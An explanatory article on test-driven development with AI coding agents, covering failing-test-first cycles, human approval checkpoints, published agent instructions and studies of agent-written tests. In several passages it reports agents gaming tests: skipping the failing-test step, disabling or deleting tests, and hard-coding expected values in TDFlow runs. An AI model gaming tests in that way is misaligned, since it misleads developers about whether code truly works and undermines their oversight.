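# Test-driven development with AI coding agents: failing tests first and human approval at each step

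## What test-driven development is and why it is used with coding agents

In test-driven development (TDD), a developer writes a small automated test for new behaviour, runs it to see it fail, and only then writes the code that makes it pass. The programmer Kent Beck was demonstrating TDD by 1995 and described it in a book in 2002. Some developers now make coding agents work the same way. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands in a loop to complete a programming task. In a strict form of the workflow, the agent stops after writing the failing test, and a person must approve the test before the agent writes the code.

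An automated test is a short program that runs part of a larger program and checks the result. This one, in Python, concerns the delivery charge in an online shop:

```python
def test_order_of_exactly_50_ships_free():
    assert shipping_cost(order_total=50) == 0
```

The second line is an assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass. If the function `shipping_cost` returns anything other than 0 for an order of 50, the test fails. A project's automated tests make up its test suite. Developers rerun the suite after a change largely to catch regressions, meaning behaviour that used to work and that the change has broken. If a programmer rewrites the discount rules next year and accidentally starts charging 5 for delivery on an order of 50, this test will fail the next time anyone runs the suite, even if nobody thought to check delivery.

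Someone has to decide whether an order of exactly 50 ships free. If the test expects free shipping at 50 but the shop's policy is "orders over 50", the test is wrong and correct code will fail it. Programmers use the word oracle for whatever decides the correct output, which can be a person, a specification, an older program, or the language model itself. When a model writes the tests, it is easy to lose track of which oracle was used. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 87 papers and other records, recommends noting separately who proposed the input, who determined the expected output, and what validated that expectation. For example, a model might choose 50 as a value to test while the shop's manager decides that the shipping charge should be 0, and calling the result an "AI-written test" would leave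 out the manager's decision.

### Red, green, refactor

In *Test Driven Development* (2002), Kent Beck says the method's goal is "clean code that works", a phrase he takes from Ron Jeffries. He gives two rules: write new code only when an automated test has failed, and eliminate duplication. These rules lead to a cycle of three phases called red, green and refactor. The first two are named after the colours that testing tools use for failing and passing tests. In the red phase, the programmer writes a small test that fails, perhaps because the function it calls does not exist yet. In the green phase, the programmer makes the test pass quickly, with ugly code if necessary. In the refactor phase, the programmer restructures the code and removes the duplication created in the green phase, while keeping all the tests passing.

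The quickest way to pass the delivery test is to write a function that always returns 0. This is legitimate in TDD. The function is wrong for an order of 20, so the programmer next writes a test for that order, and the function fails it.

Beck later restated the procedure in *Canon TDD* because he kept meeting criticism of things he had never proposed. This version starts a step earlier, with a written list of the cases the new behaviour has to cover. The programmer turns exactly one item into a runnable test, changes the code until that test and all previous ones pass, optionally refactors, and repeats this until the list is empty. Beck considers it a mistake to turn the whole list into tests at the start, because getting the first one to pass may overturn a decision that the others depend on. Test-first work in general only requires that the tests come before the code, so an agent that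 writes forty tests and then a complete module has worked test-first but has not done TDD. It may not have had a proper red phase either, since, as Liang and colleagues point out, the order of writing does not establish that anyone observed a relevant failure.

Each phase was meant to help the programmer. Writing the test first makes programmers decide how other code will call the new function before they work on its internals. It also makes them set the expected result before there is any output to copy. Beck lists pasting the program's computed value into the test as the expected value among the mistakes, because doing so removes the double check. Watching the test fail then confirms that it can fail. A test with no assertion or incorrect setup will often pass immediately.

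In the green phase, the programmer writes only enough code to pass the current test. This makes faults easy to find, because if something breaks, the cause is probably in the last few lines. James Shore, in *AoAD2 Practice*, wants feedback from each step within a minute or two and observes that people take smaller steps as they get better at TDD. He writes that the method "doesn't prevent mistakes; it reveals them." Refactoring gives the programmer a separate time to think about design, with the tests as protection. TDD can also change how programmers feel about their code, and Beck advises them to keep going until their fear has turned into boredom.

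### What studies of human programmers found

Researchers studied for years whether test-driven development worked for people before anyone tried it with AI. The studies below found that developers using it produced fewer defects but took more time, and it remains doubtful whether writing the test first was the reason.

In 2008 Nachi Nagappan of Microsoft Research and colleagues published a comparison of four teams that used TDD, three at Microsoft and one at IBM, with similar teams that did not. Chang's *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths* (2009) says they chose Microsoft projects under the same senior manager to keep the comparison fair. InfoQ's *TDD Improves Quality* (2009) reported that the TDD teams' products had 40% to 90% fewer defects per thousand lines of code before release. Kelly's *Study on benefits of TDD* reproduces the figures for each team, which show defect density at 0.61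 of the comparison team's at IBM and 0.09 for the Visual Studio team. Managers subjectively estimated that TDD added 15% to 35% to initial development time, and the teams believed that lower maintenance costs made up for it. Teams were not randomly assigned to TDD, so those that adopted it may have been better teams already.

George and Williams (2003), in *An Initial Investigation of Test Driven Development in Industry*, ran something closer to an experiment with 24 professionals from three companies, who worked in pairs. Six pairs used TDD and six used a waterfall-like process, where testing follows design and coding. Every pair wrote the same small Java program for scoring a bowling game. The TDD pairs' programs passed 18% more of the researchers' own tests, but those pairs took 16% longer. Some of the extra time arose because only one control pair wrote automated tests, although the researchers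 had asked the control pairs at two of the companies to write them after finishing the code. With only twelve pairs, the figures are fragile, and George presents them as observations without statistical validation in *Analysis and Quantification of Test Driven Development Approach*, the thesis that describes the experiment in full.

The bowling experiment also changed two things at once, because the TDD pairs wrote tests first and worked in much smaller steps. George and Williams themselves suspected that the smaller steps caused the better quality.

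Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016), in *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, tried to separate the effect of writing tests first from the effect of working in short cycles. They ran week-long workshops for 39 professionals at two companies, teaching both TDD and an alternative that also uses short cycles but has people write each test after the code. An editor plug-in logged what the participants did on three tasks, which gave 82 usable records. The researchers used the logs to compute the typical cycle length, how much it varied, the share of cycles that began with a test, and the share that went into refactoring. They measured quality as the percentage of checks a program passed in their own acceptance suite, counting only checks for features the participant had attempted.

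Shorter cycles went with better quality. Going from a typical cycle of about 50 minutes, the longest in the data, to the average of eight corresponded to a gain of up to 14%, with little further gain below five or ten minutes. Steadier cycles also went with better quality, but the evidence was weaker. The share of test-first cycles explained so little of the variation in quality that the final statistical model left it out. More refactoring went with lower quality, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that people were adding new, untested code while refactoring. Two earlier controlled experiments that Fucci and colleagues cite kept step size comparable between the groups and also found no effect from the order of writing tests and code.

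This is decent evidence that small steps matter more than whether tests come first, but it is limited. The final model explained only about 12% of the variation in quality between records. Few participants worked test-first most of the time (in the median record, only a third of the cycles began with a test), so the study provides little evidence about people who do so consistently. Participants also knew all the requirements from the start, and the researchers concede that writing tests first could help people discover requirements that are unclear. The result doesn't justify skipping tests, since the workshops taught everyone to write them along the way.

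### Why people apply it to agents

An agent can write tests in seconds, which weakens the old objection that TDD takes too long. A stronger reason to use TDD with agents is the amount of code they produce. In *TDD inside the agent loop*, Birgitta Böckeler of the consultancy Thoughtworks describes asking an agent for a small program that turns lines of raw data into a plain-text report. In one run, without being told to practise TDD, the agent wrote 497 lines of program and 881 lines of tests. Few people will read that much code closely, especially several times a day.

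Developers tend to read the agent's summary, which typically says that the feature works. The same model wrote the code and the summary, so if it misunderstood the task, the summary will unintentionally misdescribe the result. A test result comes from running the program, so anyone can repeat it, and it does not depend on the agent's assessment of its own work. It does still depend on the oracle, which is the source of the test's expected answer. If the agent invented that answer, a passing test shows only that the code matches the agent's interpretation of the request.

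For this reason the workflow combines two controls. First, the new test must fail before the change and pass after it, and a script can check both. Second, the agent stops at an approval point, where a person must accept the test before work continues.

The mechanical control and human approval catch different mistakes. Suppose the shop's policy is free shipping on orders over 50, and the agent writes the test shown earlier, which expects free shipping for an order of exactly 50. The test fails while the function does not exist and passes once the agent has written it, so it satisfies the mechanical control even though the shop will wrongly ship those orders free. Someone who knows the policy can spot the error in a single line. But if a test reads well and never reaches the new code because of a mistake in its setup, a reviewer may well approve it. The script will catch that error because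 the test passes before the new code exists.

Böckeler distinguishes three arrangements by the human's role. In the one she calls by far the most common today, the developer prompts the agent to write failing tests one at a time, make each pass, and continue without human involvement. The mechanical control nominally remains, but the agent now operates it. Böckeler objects that a failing test proves something only if someone checks why it fails. In her trials, agents sometimes skipped the failing-test step or wrote so much code in advance that the next test passed immediately. Her small experiment found no clear benefit from this arrangement.

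At the other end, a human decides what the tests should check and what results to expect, and the AI writes the implementation. The human either writes the tests in code or describes scenarios in ordinary language, which the AI first translates into code. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for this division of labour, in which several specialised agents propose a change, run the tests, debug each failure and try again. Given human-written tests, the system solved 94.3% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. These were the tests that the benchmark uses for scoring and normally hides, so the system had an exact specification to work from. In ordinary work somebody has to write that specification, which is the laborious part.

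The remaining arrangement is a review checkpoint, in which the AI writes a failing test, a human checks that it tests the wanted behaviour, and the AI then writes the implementation. The person reads a few lines instead of several hundred, and does so before there is any code to throw away. Writing the test first also has a purpose here that the studies of human programmers could not have measured. A programmer working alone already knows what the code is for and may lose little by writing the test second. With an agent, the person who knows what the code is for isn't the one writing it, and a short, exact test gives that person a chance to correct a misunderstanding. Böckeler doubts that writing the test first still has a purpose when no human reviews the test before the agent writes the code.

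## One full cycle, from request to commit

Suppose the manager of an online shop wants orders of 100 or more to get 10 percent off, and a developer asks a coding agent to add the discount. In the strict form of the workflow, they go through these steps:

1. The agent lists the behaviours wanted, and the developer corrects the list.
2. The agent turns one item into a test.
3. The agent runs the test and shows that it fails.
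4. The developer approves the test.
5. The agent writes the least code that passes it.
6. The agent runs the whole test suite.
7. The developer approves the change.
8. The agent tidies the code, keeping every test passing.
9. The agent commits the result, which means recording it in the project's version history.

Steps 2 to 9 repeat until the list is empty.

### Listing the behaviours

The agent starts by breaking the request into cases that are specific enough to test. Its draft for the discount might be:

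```
[ ] an order of 120 costs 108
[ ] an order of 80 costs 80
[ ] an order of exactly 100 costs 90
[ ] a negative total raises an error
```

The developer looks for items that are wrong, missing or unrequested. Here the developer deletes the last item, because the shop's checkout already rejects negative totals, and adds "the checkout charges the discounted total", which the agent left out. Without that item, the agent could write a correct discount function that the rest of the shop never uses. Rejecting an item at this stage takes one edit to a text file.

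Course slides from UT Austin include a good question to ask about a vague request: "What failing observation would prove the behavior is absent?" If the request is "an order of 120 costs 108", the answer is that the shop charges 120. "Discounts work properly" has no such answer, so it isn't ready to become a test.

Tweag's handbook on agentic coding includes a prompt for drafting these lists. It tells the agent to turn business rules into a checklist of tests and code changes, avoid assumptions, and ask the user any questions first. The sample output is tidy, but its gaps show why someone should read the list. One sample rule takes 5% off subtotals greater than $1,000, and the agent's list has a test for a subtotal above $1,000 but none for exactly $1,000. Another rule subtracts $15 from any order of ten or more items, so ten items at $1 each would produce a negative bill, and nothing on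 the list covers that case.

Someone also has to choose which test comes first. meresoftware's *The Next Test* recommends the one that needs the simplest change to the code, a rule from the programmer Robert Martin. By that rule, the developer might start with the order of 80, which only needs a function that returns its input. A developer working with an agent has good reason to start with the order of 120 instead, because that test is the most likely to expose a misunderstanding of the request.

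### The failing test and its approval

The agent writes one test and nothing else:

```python
from discount import discounted_total

def test_order_of_120_costs_108():
    assert discounted_total(120) == 108
```

`discount.py` doesn't exist yet, so the testing tool (pytest, in this example) stops with an import error before it reaches the assertion. Beck would accept that as the first failure, but Jesse Vincent is stricter in *test-driven-development skill (obra/superpowers)*. A skill is a reusable set of instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task, and this one belongs to a collection called Superpowers. Vincent tells the agent to fix any error and rerun the test until it "fails correctly", meaning that it fails with the expected message and because the feature is missing. The stricter rule makes sense here because the import error would look the same if the test expected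 118 or 7.

The agent therefore adds a placeholder that charges the full price:

```python
def discounted_total(total):
    return total
```

Now the test reaches its assertion, and the output (shortened) is informative:

```
>       assert discounted_total(120) == 108
E       assert 120 == 108
E        +  where 120 = discounted_total(120)

FAILED test_discount.py::test_order_of_120_costs_108 - assert 120 == 108
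```

If the test had passed, the agent would have gone back to step 2, because a pass would have meant that either the shop already gave the discount or the test didn't check for it.

The agent then stops and shows the developer the test and the failure. The developer mainly has to decide whether 108 is the right answer. An agent could reasonably have read "10 percent off" as applying only to the part of the order above 100, in which case the test would expect 118 and the failing run would not reveal the mistake.

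The developer should also check that the expected value is a plain number. Vincent wants expected results worked out by hand, because a test that computes them with the program's own code will pass even if that code is wrong.

If the developer refuses the test, the agent rewrites it and runs it again, and the new version must also fail. Sometimes the list of planned tests needs correcting too. If the refused test expected 118, the agent would probably also write a test expecting an order of exactly 100 to cost 100, so the list item for that order needs correcting first. The only implementation code that might have to be redone at this stage is a two-line placeholder.

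### The code, the suite and the second approval

Once the developer has approved the test, the agent writes just enough code to pass it:

```python
def discounted_total(total):
    return total * 0.9
```

This gives every order a discount, including an order of 80, and the next test will expose that. Shore suggests the first piece of behaviour should take less than five lines of code. Agents tend to write more, and Vincent illustrates this with a function that should retry a failed operation three times. The acceptable version is a short loop, while the rejected one adds settings for the number of retries and the delay between them, plus a function to call after each attempt. In the discount example, the equivalent would be a configurable system of discount tiers.

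The agent runs the new test, and then the whole suite, which in this shop already had 46 tests:

```
$ pytest test_discount.py
1 passed in 0.01s

$ pytest
47 passed in 1.31s
```

If the new test still fails, the agent has to change the code and leave the approved test alone. If an older test fails, the agent has probably caused a regression and should fix it before asking for review.

The developer now looks at the test results and the diff, which lists the lines added and removed. The developer settled what the code should do at the first approval, and at this second one checks whether the agent did only that, in a way that suits the project, without touching the approved test. In *Augmented Coding*, a 2025 essay about building a database component with an agent, Beck lists three warning signs he watched for: the agent going round in loops, adding functionality he hadn't asked for (even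 a reasonable next step), or cheating, for example by disabling or deleting tests.

If the developer refuses the change at this stage, the agent goes back to step 5. It discards the code and keeps the test, which fails again and still describes what the developer wants. If the developer objects to behaviour that no test covers, it is best to add an item to the list, so that the correction becomes a test and doesn't depend on the agent remembering a chat message. The discount for an order of 80 is already on the list, so the developer can approve the change knowing it is incomplete, provided nobody releases it to customers yet.

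### The remaining items, tidying and the commit

The second test expects an order of 80 to cost 80. It fails with `assert 72.0 == 80`, the developer approves it, and the agent adds a condition:

```python
def discounted_total(total):
    if total >= 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

The third test, for an order of exactly 100, passes the first time it runs. The earlier tests would have passed with either `>` or `>=`, but the agent had read the whole request and used `>=` before any test required it, as agents often did in the experiment in *TDD inside the agent loop*.

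Vincent lists a test that passes immediately among the signs that the agent should delete its code and start over. Starting over seems excessive for one character. A simpler remedy is to change `>=` to `>` temporarily, watch the test fail with `assert 100 == 90`, and change it back. The developer then knows that the test catches an error at the boundary.

With three tests passing, the agent can tidy the code. The numbers 100 and 0.9 don't explain themselves, so it gives them names:

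```python
DISCOUNT_THRESHOLD = 100
DISCOUNT_RATE = 0.10

def discounted_total(total):
    if total >= DISCOUNT_THRESHOLD:
        return total * (1 - DISCOUNT_RATE)
    return total
```

The agent runs the suite again. If it had typed `>` by mistake, the test for an order of exactly 100 would now fail, and the agent would undo the tidying. The developer may also reject the new version as harder to read. In either case, the project goes back to the code the developer last approved.

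The developer approved the code before the agent tidied it, so a single commit at the end would record a version that nobody reviewed. Making two commits, one before the tidying and one after, solves this problem. Swett's *My Agent Skill for Test-Driven Development* has the agent commit before it refactors. Beck's instructions to his agent also forbid mixing behavioural and structural changes in one commit. They allow a commit only when all tests pass, the tools report no warnings and the change is one logical unit. Each commit message must state whether the change is behavioural or structural. A developer reviewing a structural commit then knows that the program should behave exactly as before.

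The last item on the list connects the function to the checkout. Until now no other code used `discounted_total`, so it couldn't have broken the older tests. Suppose one of them checks that the checkout charges 150 for an order of 150. It will now fail, because the new price is 135. The manager asked for the change, so the failure isn't a regression, but an agent shouldn't decide that by itself. It should show the developer the old test and the proposed new value, and wait for approval as it would with a new test.

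### What the published versions require

Several developers and companies have published instructions for working this way, and most leave out some of the steps above. Willison's *Red/green TDD* (February 2026) gives the shortest version, a single phrase to add to a prompt. Spec Kit's *Core Principles* is closest to the strict form. Spec Kit is GitHub's open-source toolkit for taking an agent from a written specification to working code. Each project that uses it has a "constitution", which Microsoft (2025) describes as a set of non-negotiable principles, and one article of the sample constitution covers testing. Real Python's *TDD With AI Agents*, a tutorial by Yuka Tamura updated in November 2026, has the person do the most work. The table compares these three with the instructions from Vincent and Beck.

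| Version | Tests written before the code | Seeing the test fail | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | The tests for the request | Required | None |
| Vincent | One at a time | Required, with a check of the reason | Only for exceptions to the rules |
| Beck | One at a time, from a list | Asks for a failing test, with no separate step to run it | The person starts each cycle, with no stop between test and code |
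| Spec Kit | The unit tests, as a set | Required, after approval | The tests |
| Real Python | The first by the person, the rest drafted by the agent | Defines TDD as starting from a failing test | The tests and the final diff |

In his example prompt, Willison asks for a Python function that extracts headers from a text, and he ends the prompt with "Use red/green TDD." He says every good model treats the phrase as an instruction to write the tests first, confirm that they fail, and then write the code. He recommends this because agents may write code that doesn't work or that nobody needs, and because a growing project needs tests to protect existing features.

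The phrase doesn't guarantee that the agent runs anything. Willison noted in *Changes to Red/green TDD* (2026) that ChatGPT wrote the code and the tests without running them until he told it to use its code environment. Coding agents normally run commands by default, so this is mainly a problem with ordinary chat. The discount example also shows a limit to his point about unneeded code. A function can pass all its tests even if the checkout never calls it, unless somebody puts the checkout on the list.

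Vincent asks for the same order at much greater length. His central rule is that the agent may not write production code without a failing test, and must delete any it has written without one, not keep it for reference. The skill includes replies to eleven excuses for skipping the procedure. His best argument is that someone writing tests after the code asks "what does this do?", while someone writing them first asks "what should this do?" That is sound for a programmer who decides the requirements, but an agent that has misread the request will answer the second question wrongly, and Vincent's cycle has no step where a person would notice. The agent consults its "human partner" before skipping TDD for throwaway prototypes, generated code and configuration files, and may ask for help when it doesn't know how to test something. Nous Research's *Test-Driven Development (TDD)*, the skill supplied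 with the company's Hermes agent, has the same rule and the same three exceptions.

In Beck's version, a person stays nearby, but the agent doesn't wait for approval of the test. He keeps his list of tests in `plan.md`. When he types "go", the agent finds the next unmarked test, writes it, and then writes only enough code to pass it. In practice he supervised more closely, proposing particular tests, such as adding the keys in reverse order, and then checking whether the agent had done what he asked. He adopted this approach to stop the agent from coding ahead, after his first two attempts became so complex that it stalled completely. He was satisfied with the correctness and speed of the third attempt but less happy with its code quality. This is one expert's experience on one project, whose design he was also changing as he went, so it can't show how much the TDD instructions contributed.

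A reader who commented on the essay found that agents often ignored instructions to follow the TDD cycle. The reader's solution was an editor extension that records the current phase in a file, which the agent reads before doing anything. Only the reader can switch to the next phase, which adds the missing stop between the test and the code and leaves time to review each result.

The test-first article in Spec Kit's documentation sets out four steps. The agent writes unit tests, the user validates and approves them, someone confirms that they fail, and only then does the agent write the implementation. The stated reasons are that this defines behaviour before implementation, produces documentation in the form of tests, and prevents a "generate code and hope it works" approach. Approval comes before the failing run, so the user may approve a test that already passes. Running the tests before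 approval takes almost no extra effort and lets the reviewer read the failure message alongside the test.

Installing Spec Kit does not automatically give a team this procedure. The article belongs to a list of what successful constitutions "typically include", and each project writes its own constitution. Spec Kit's standard template for breaking work into tasks includes tests only on request. GitHub's *Spec Kit*, in its description of version 1.0.0, gives "enforce test-first task ordering" as an example of what a team could add with a preset, a package that changes the default templates. The human checkpoints that GitHub emphasises come earlier in the process. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* asks the user to check whether the specification captures what they want and whether the plan fits real-world constraints.

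Some projects write the stricter rule into their constitutions. Reimes committed a constitution that forbids implementation code until the user has reviewed and explicitly approved the unit tests, and the tests have then run and failed. The sample constitution in Xebia's *building software with spec kit* also requires approved tests before any implementation code. These rules are instructions in a text file, so an agent can skip them unless something blocks it.

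Real Python's tutorial involves a person because otherwise, Tamura writes, "all you know is that the agent agrees with itself." The reader builds a small program that compares version numbers, starting by defining its contract (what it should accept and return) and writing one test by hand. The agent then drafts more tests. The reader strengthens these tests by looking for rules they miss and cases where the program should fail, then locks them before the agent starts the implementation. Finally, the reader reviews the diff. MIT's *Agentic Coding* course notes similarly recommend writing the tests or having the agent help, then auditing them.

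None of these five versions combines Beck's single test at a time with human approval of each test. In the two versions where a person approves the tests, the approval happens in batches, so they are test-first but not TDD as *Canon TDD* defines it. This is probably because batches interrupt the developer less. The discount needed four tests and three code changes, so the developer in the example had to stop for approval at least seven times, for a function of a few lines and its connection to the checkout. Approving all four tests together would have reduced that to two stops, one for the tests and one for the code.

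Approving tests in a batch can also create extra work. If the developer's answer to the first test changes the meaning of the others, the agent has to rewrite them all, as it would after confusing 108 with 118. A sensible compromise is for the developer to approve a feature's first test separately, because it settles the main interpretation, and then approve the rest together. Real Python's tutorial does something similar by having the person write the first test. The amount of procedure can also depend on the task. The UT Austin slides describe Superpowers as adjusting it for quick experiments, limited changes and changes to the program's architecture.

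### Starting from a bug report

For a bug fix, the list begins with the report, and the first test has to reproduce the bug. Suppose a customer places an order of 100.01 and the payment company rejects the charge, because the shop has asked for 90.009 and the currency has only two decimal places. None of the approved tests used an amount with cents. The agent writes this one:

```python
def test_discounted_total_rounds_to_the_nearest_cent():
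    assert discounted_total(100.01) == 90.01
```

The test fails with `assert 90.009 == 90.01`. The function already exists, so the agent needs no placeholder. The developer can compare the failure with the customer's report, which gives the same amount, 90.009. This is good evidence that the agent has found the same bug. If the test passes, or fails with a different value, the agent hasn't reproduced the problem and shouldn't start fixing it.

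The developer still has to approve the expected answer, since the report shows that 90.009 is wrong without establishing what is right. The shop might round to the nearest cent, or always round down in the customer's favour, which would make the price 90.00. If the policy is the nearest cent, the agent changes one line:

```python
        return round(total * (1 - DISCOUNT_RATE), 2)
```

The new test and the older ones now pass. The agent might reasonably suggest storing all prices as whole numbers of cents, which would prevent many similar bugs. That change would affect the entire shop, so it belongs on the list as separate work.

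Reproducing the bug first is most useful when the agent has the wrong diagnosis. Atomic Object's *How I Made AI Respect TDD* describes an authentication problem in which a Python application stopped because something called a nonexistent function named "verify", which appeared nowhere in the developer's own code. The agent kept assuming that the libraries needed updating, although they were up to date, and each attempt required a slow rebuild. To understand the error, the developer made the agent reproduce it in failing tests. The developer could then check each new theory with a quick test instead of another rebuild.

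Vincent's rule is "Never fix bugs without a test." His example is a form that accepts an empty email address. The test checks for the message "Email required", fails because the form returns no error, and passes once the agent adds the validation. Spec Kit's optional bug workflow puts the test after the fix, with separate commands to assess the bug, fix it and test the fix. If the agent waits until the last stage to write a test, the test will probably pass straight away, and the developer will have to remove the fix temporarily to find out whether the test can detect the bug.

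## Deciding who writes the tests

In the discount example, a developer read every test. If the agent had worked alone and written a test that required a total of 118 for an order of 120, it would then have written code that charges 118. The whole suite would have passed, and the manager would have learned of the mistake when a customer complained.

A test can expose a misreading of the specification only if its expected answer comes from somewhere other than the interpretation behind the code. A team can get its tests from a person, from the agent that will write the code, or from a separate agent that sees only the specification. These options differ in cost and in how independent the tests are of that interpretation.

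Writing the test first keeps the agent from copying its answer out of the code, but it does nothing to correct a misreading.

### When the model has already seen the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much worse a model's tests are when it has already seen faulty code. To collect faulty programs that models had really written, they had five models (Llama 3.3, Claude Haiku 4.5, a DeepSeek model, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) each write ten solutions per task from the description alone. The tasks came from the benchmarks HumanEval+ and MBPP, which contain short Python exercises, and BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 harder tasks that often use external software libraries.

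The researchers ran these solutions against the benchmarks' own tests and kept those that gave at least one wrong output. They dropped programs that crashed or failed more than half of the tests, because those faults were too easy to find. If several faulty programs remained for a task, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

The models then wrote tests in two situations. In one, the conversation already contained the request and the faulty program, presented as the model's own answer, and the user asked for tests. In the other, the model got only the task description in a fresh conversation. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct one. The tests from fresh conversations detected about 25% of the faults, and the tests written after the code detected about 14%. Every model detected more faults without the code, with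 gains ranging from 8 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 18 for GPT-4.1-mini.

A related experiment helps to explain the difference. Adding the faulty code to the task description lowered detection by 13 points on average, while adding the description to the code raised it by only 2 points, which was not statistically significant. A model given both apparently bases its tests mostly on what the code does rather than on the description. Prompting the models to summarise the code first, reason step by step, or check their own tests afterwards still left detection 13 to 16 points below what the description alone achieved. Even deliberately vague descriptions without the code led to better detection than a full description with it.

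The tests written from the description alone probably detected more faults because their expected answers were right more often, although Konstantinou and colleagues did not measure this directly. There were no more of these tests than of the others, and they ran about the same share of the program's lines. In many cases they triggered the faulty behaviour less often. The explanation would fit the analysis in *Nexus* (2025) of incorrect tests written by a small model, GPT-4.1-nano. On each of seven benchmarks, about 80% or more of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected output, and the rest had a wrong input.

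At a detection rate of 25%, the tests still missed three out of four faulty programs. The experiment was deliberately hard. It used only tasks that a model had already got wrong, and the researchers kept the faults that were hardest to find. Most of the models were also small and cheap, and well behind the best now available. Even so, hiding the code is clearly not enough to make a model's tests trustworthy. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) similarly found that taking expected results from the written specification improved fault detection, but that people still had to check those results.

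Konstantinou and colleagues call their fresh-conversation arrangement "test-driven", but nobody wrote code to pass those tests. The experiment measured the effect of hiding the code, so it provides little evidence about TDD cycles, though it does suggest a weakness in them. An agent that works on one test at a time writes only the first test without seeing any code. When it writes the second, the code from the first cycle is in its context and may influence the answer it expects. Listing behaviours with their expected answers before any code exists reduces this risk. If the list includes "an order of exactly 100 costs 90", the agent only has to copy that value into a test later.

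### A separate agent for the tests

A team can go further and have a second agent write the tests from the specification and the function's name, without seeing the code or the conversation that produced it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) tried this on three small services, for documents and payments, room booking, and equipment loans. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service and wrote tests for it. The same model, in a fresh context, then wrote another set of tests from the specification. The researchers ran both sets on 46 versions of the services, each with one deliberate fault. The builder's tests detected 85.1% of the faults on average, and the separate agent's tests detected 90.6%. When the separate agent could also read the code afterwards and add more tests, detection rose to 95.4%.

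This is a modest gain. The builder's own programs were correct in all 15 runs, so there was no shared misreading to catch, but the builder had followed some subtle rules without testing them. For example, the payment service uses a key to recognise repeated requests so that it doesn't charge a customer twice, and the key has to belong to the user, not to one login session. The builder always got this right, but its tests would still have passed if a later change had broken it. A second agent is useful partly because it thinks of different cases.

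Using a separate agent also produces useful questions about the specification. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in one specification, including whether a payment request may have an empty key. The separate agent flagged that point in three of five runs when it worked from the specification alone, while the builder never did. In a test-first workflow, a person could answer such a question before any code depended on the answer.

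Harder programs provide better evidence of shared errors. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave agents tasks in finite element analysis, a numerical method for calculating, for example, how a structure bends or vibrates. The agents could run and revise their code before submitting it, yet 249 completed runs ended with a wrong program. AI judges examined the records and concluded that in 28.5% of these runs the agent's tests shared an error with its code. Inadequate test coverage was much more common, at 73.1% (a run could have both problems). Shared errors are frequent enough to worry about, but an agent that tests its own work is more likely to leave the faulty case untested.

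When the models had one attempt and could not run anything, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the best code but not the best tests. Its programs were correct 87.1% of the time, the highest rate of any model, but only 49.9% of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra scored about 82% on both tasks. A team that uses separate agents for coding and testing can choose a different model for each.

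Hamdi and colleagues then paired these two models, one as coder and the other as tester. The tester could run the program but not read its source. The coder received written feedback and the names of failing tests, but never the tests themselves. The best result was an estimated 88.8% chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed, while no single agent exceeded 78.8%. The single-agent trials used six other models and included neither Fable 5.1 nor GPT-6 Astra, so part of the improvement may come from using stronger models rather than from separating the roles.

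Models from different companies may make some of the same mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, tested this on programs, repeating a 1986 experiment that had used human programmers. They had 23 models, running in five coding-agent systems, write the same missile-defence program in up to three languages. The 48 versions that passed a screening test then ran on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their errors had been independent.

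Many of these failures came from the check for whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them and is far larger when the points lie almost in a straight line. Several of the agent systems made this mistake, and a model that makes it in code may well make it when working out the expected answer for a test. Liang and colleagues give a similar warning about systems that trust an expected answer because several generated programs agree on it.

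Using several models did help on average. When Ron and colleagues combined the versions in threes and took the majority answer, the mean number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. A second model will catch some of the first one's errors, but probably not those that the problem tends to cause in any model. In Sion and April's study, replacing the separate agent with GPT-5.5 reduced detection to 85.1%, no better than the builder's own tests. They tried only one alternative model, which may have been a weaker tester. A fresh context seems more valuable than a different vendor, though the evidence is limited.

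### Tests written by a person

A person who knows what the program is for does not depend on a model's reading of the request. TDFlow, the system that Han and colleagues built, shows how much an agent can do with good human-written tests. It has four sub-agents, each a language model with a narrow job:

- One looks through the project's files and proposes a change, but can't edit anything.
- One corrects a proposed change that doesn't fit the current files.
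- One takes a single failing test, steps through it with a debugger, and reports why it failed.
- One writes tests from the issue description if there are no human-written ones.

The system runs the tests after each proposal and sends the debugging reports back to the first sub-agent, which tries again.

TDFlow solved 94.3% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with human-written tests and 68.0% with tests it wrote itself, according to the paper's table of results. (The introduction gives 69.8% for the second figure.) The two percentages probably cover different sets of tasks. Han and colleagues could not run 45 of the 500 tasks, and 94.3% is only possible as a share of the other 455, but no whole number of tasks out of 455 gives 68.0%. Counting the 45 tasks as failures would lower the first figure to about 86%, which still leaves a large gap.

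To explain the gap, Han and colleagues calculated a "bad test rate" for each issue, the share of generated tests that did not reproduce the problem. A good test had to fail on the original code and pass with the project's real fix. TDFlow solved 93.3% of the issues whose generated tests were all good, almost the same rate as with human-written tests. The researchers conclude that it doesn't matter who writes a test as long as it captures the right behaviour.

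That is plausible, but the issues for which all of a model's tests are good are probably also the clearest and easiest to fix. Bad tests do particular harm in TDFlow because it can't change a test once it starts working on the solution. Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, wrote the tests, and a current model would probably write fewer bad ones.

An agent can game even good tests, for instance by hard-coding the expected values. Three programmers inspected 800 TDFlow runs with human-written tests (500 on SWE-bench Verified and 300 on the smaller SWE-bench Lite) and found seven cases of gaming. TDFlow blocked changes to the test folders, which ruled out the simplest ways to cheat.

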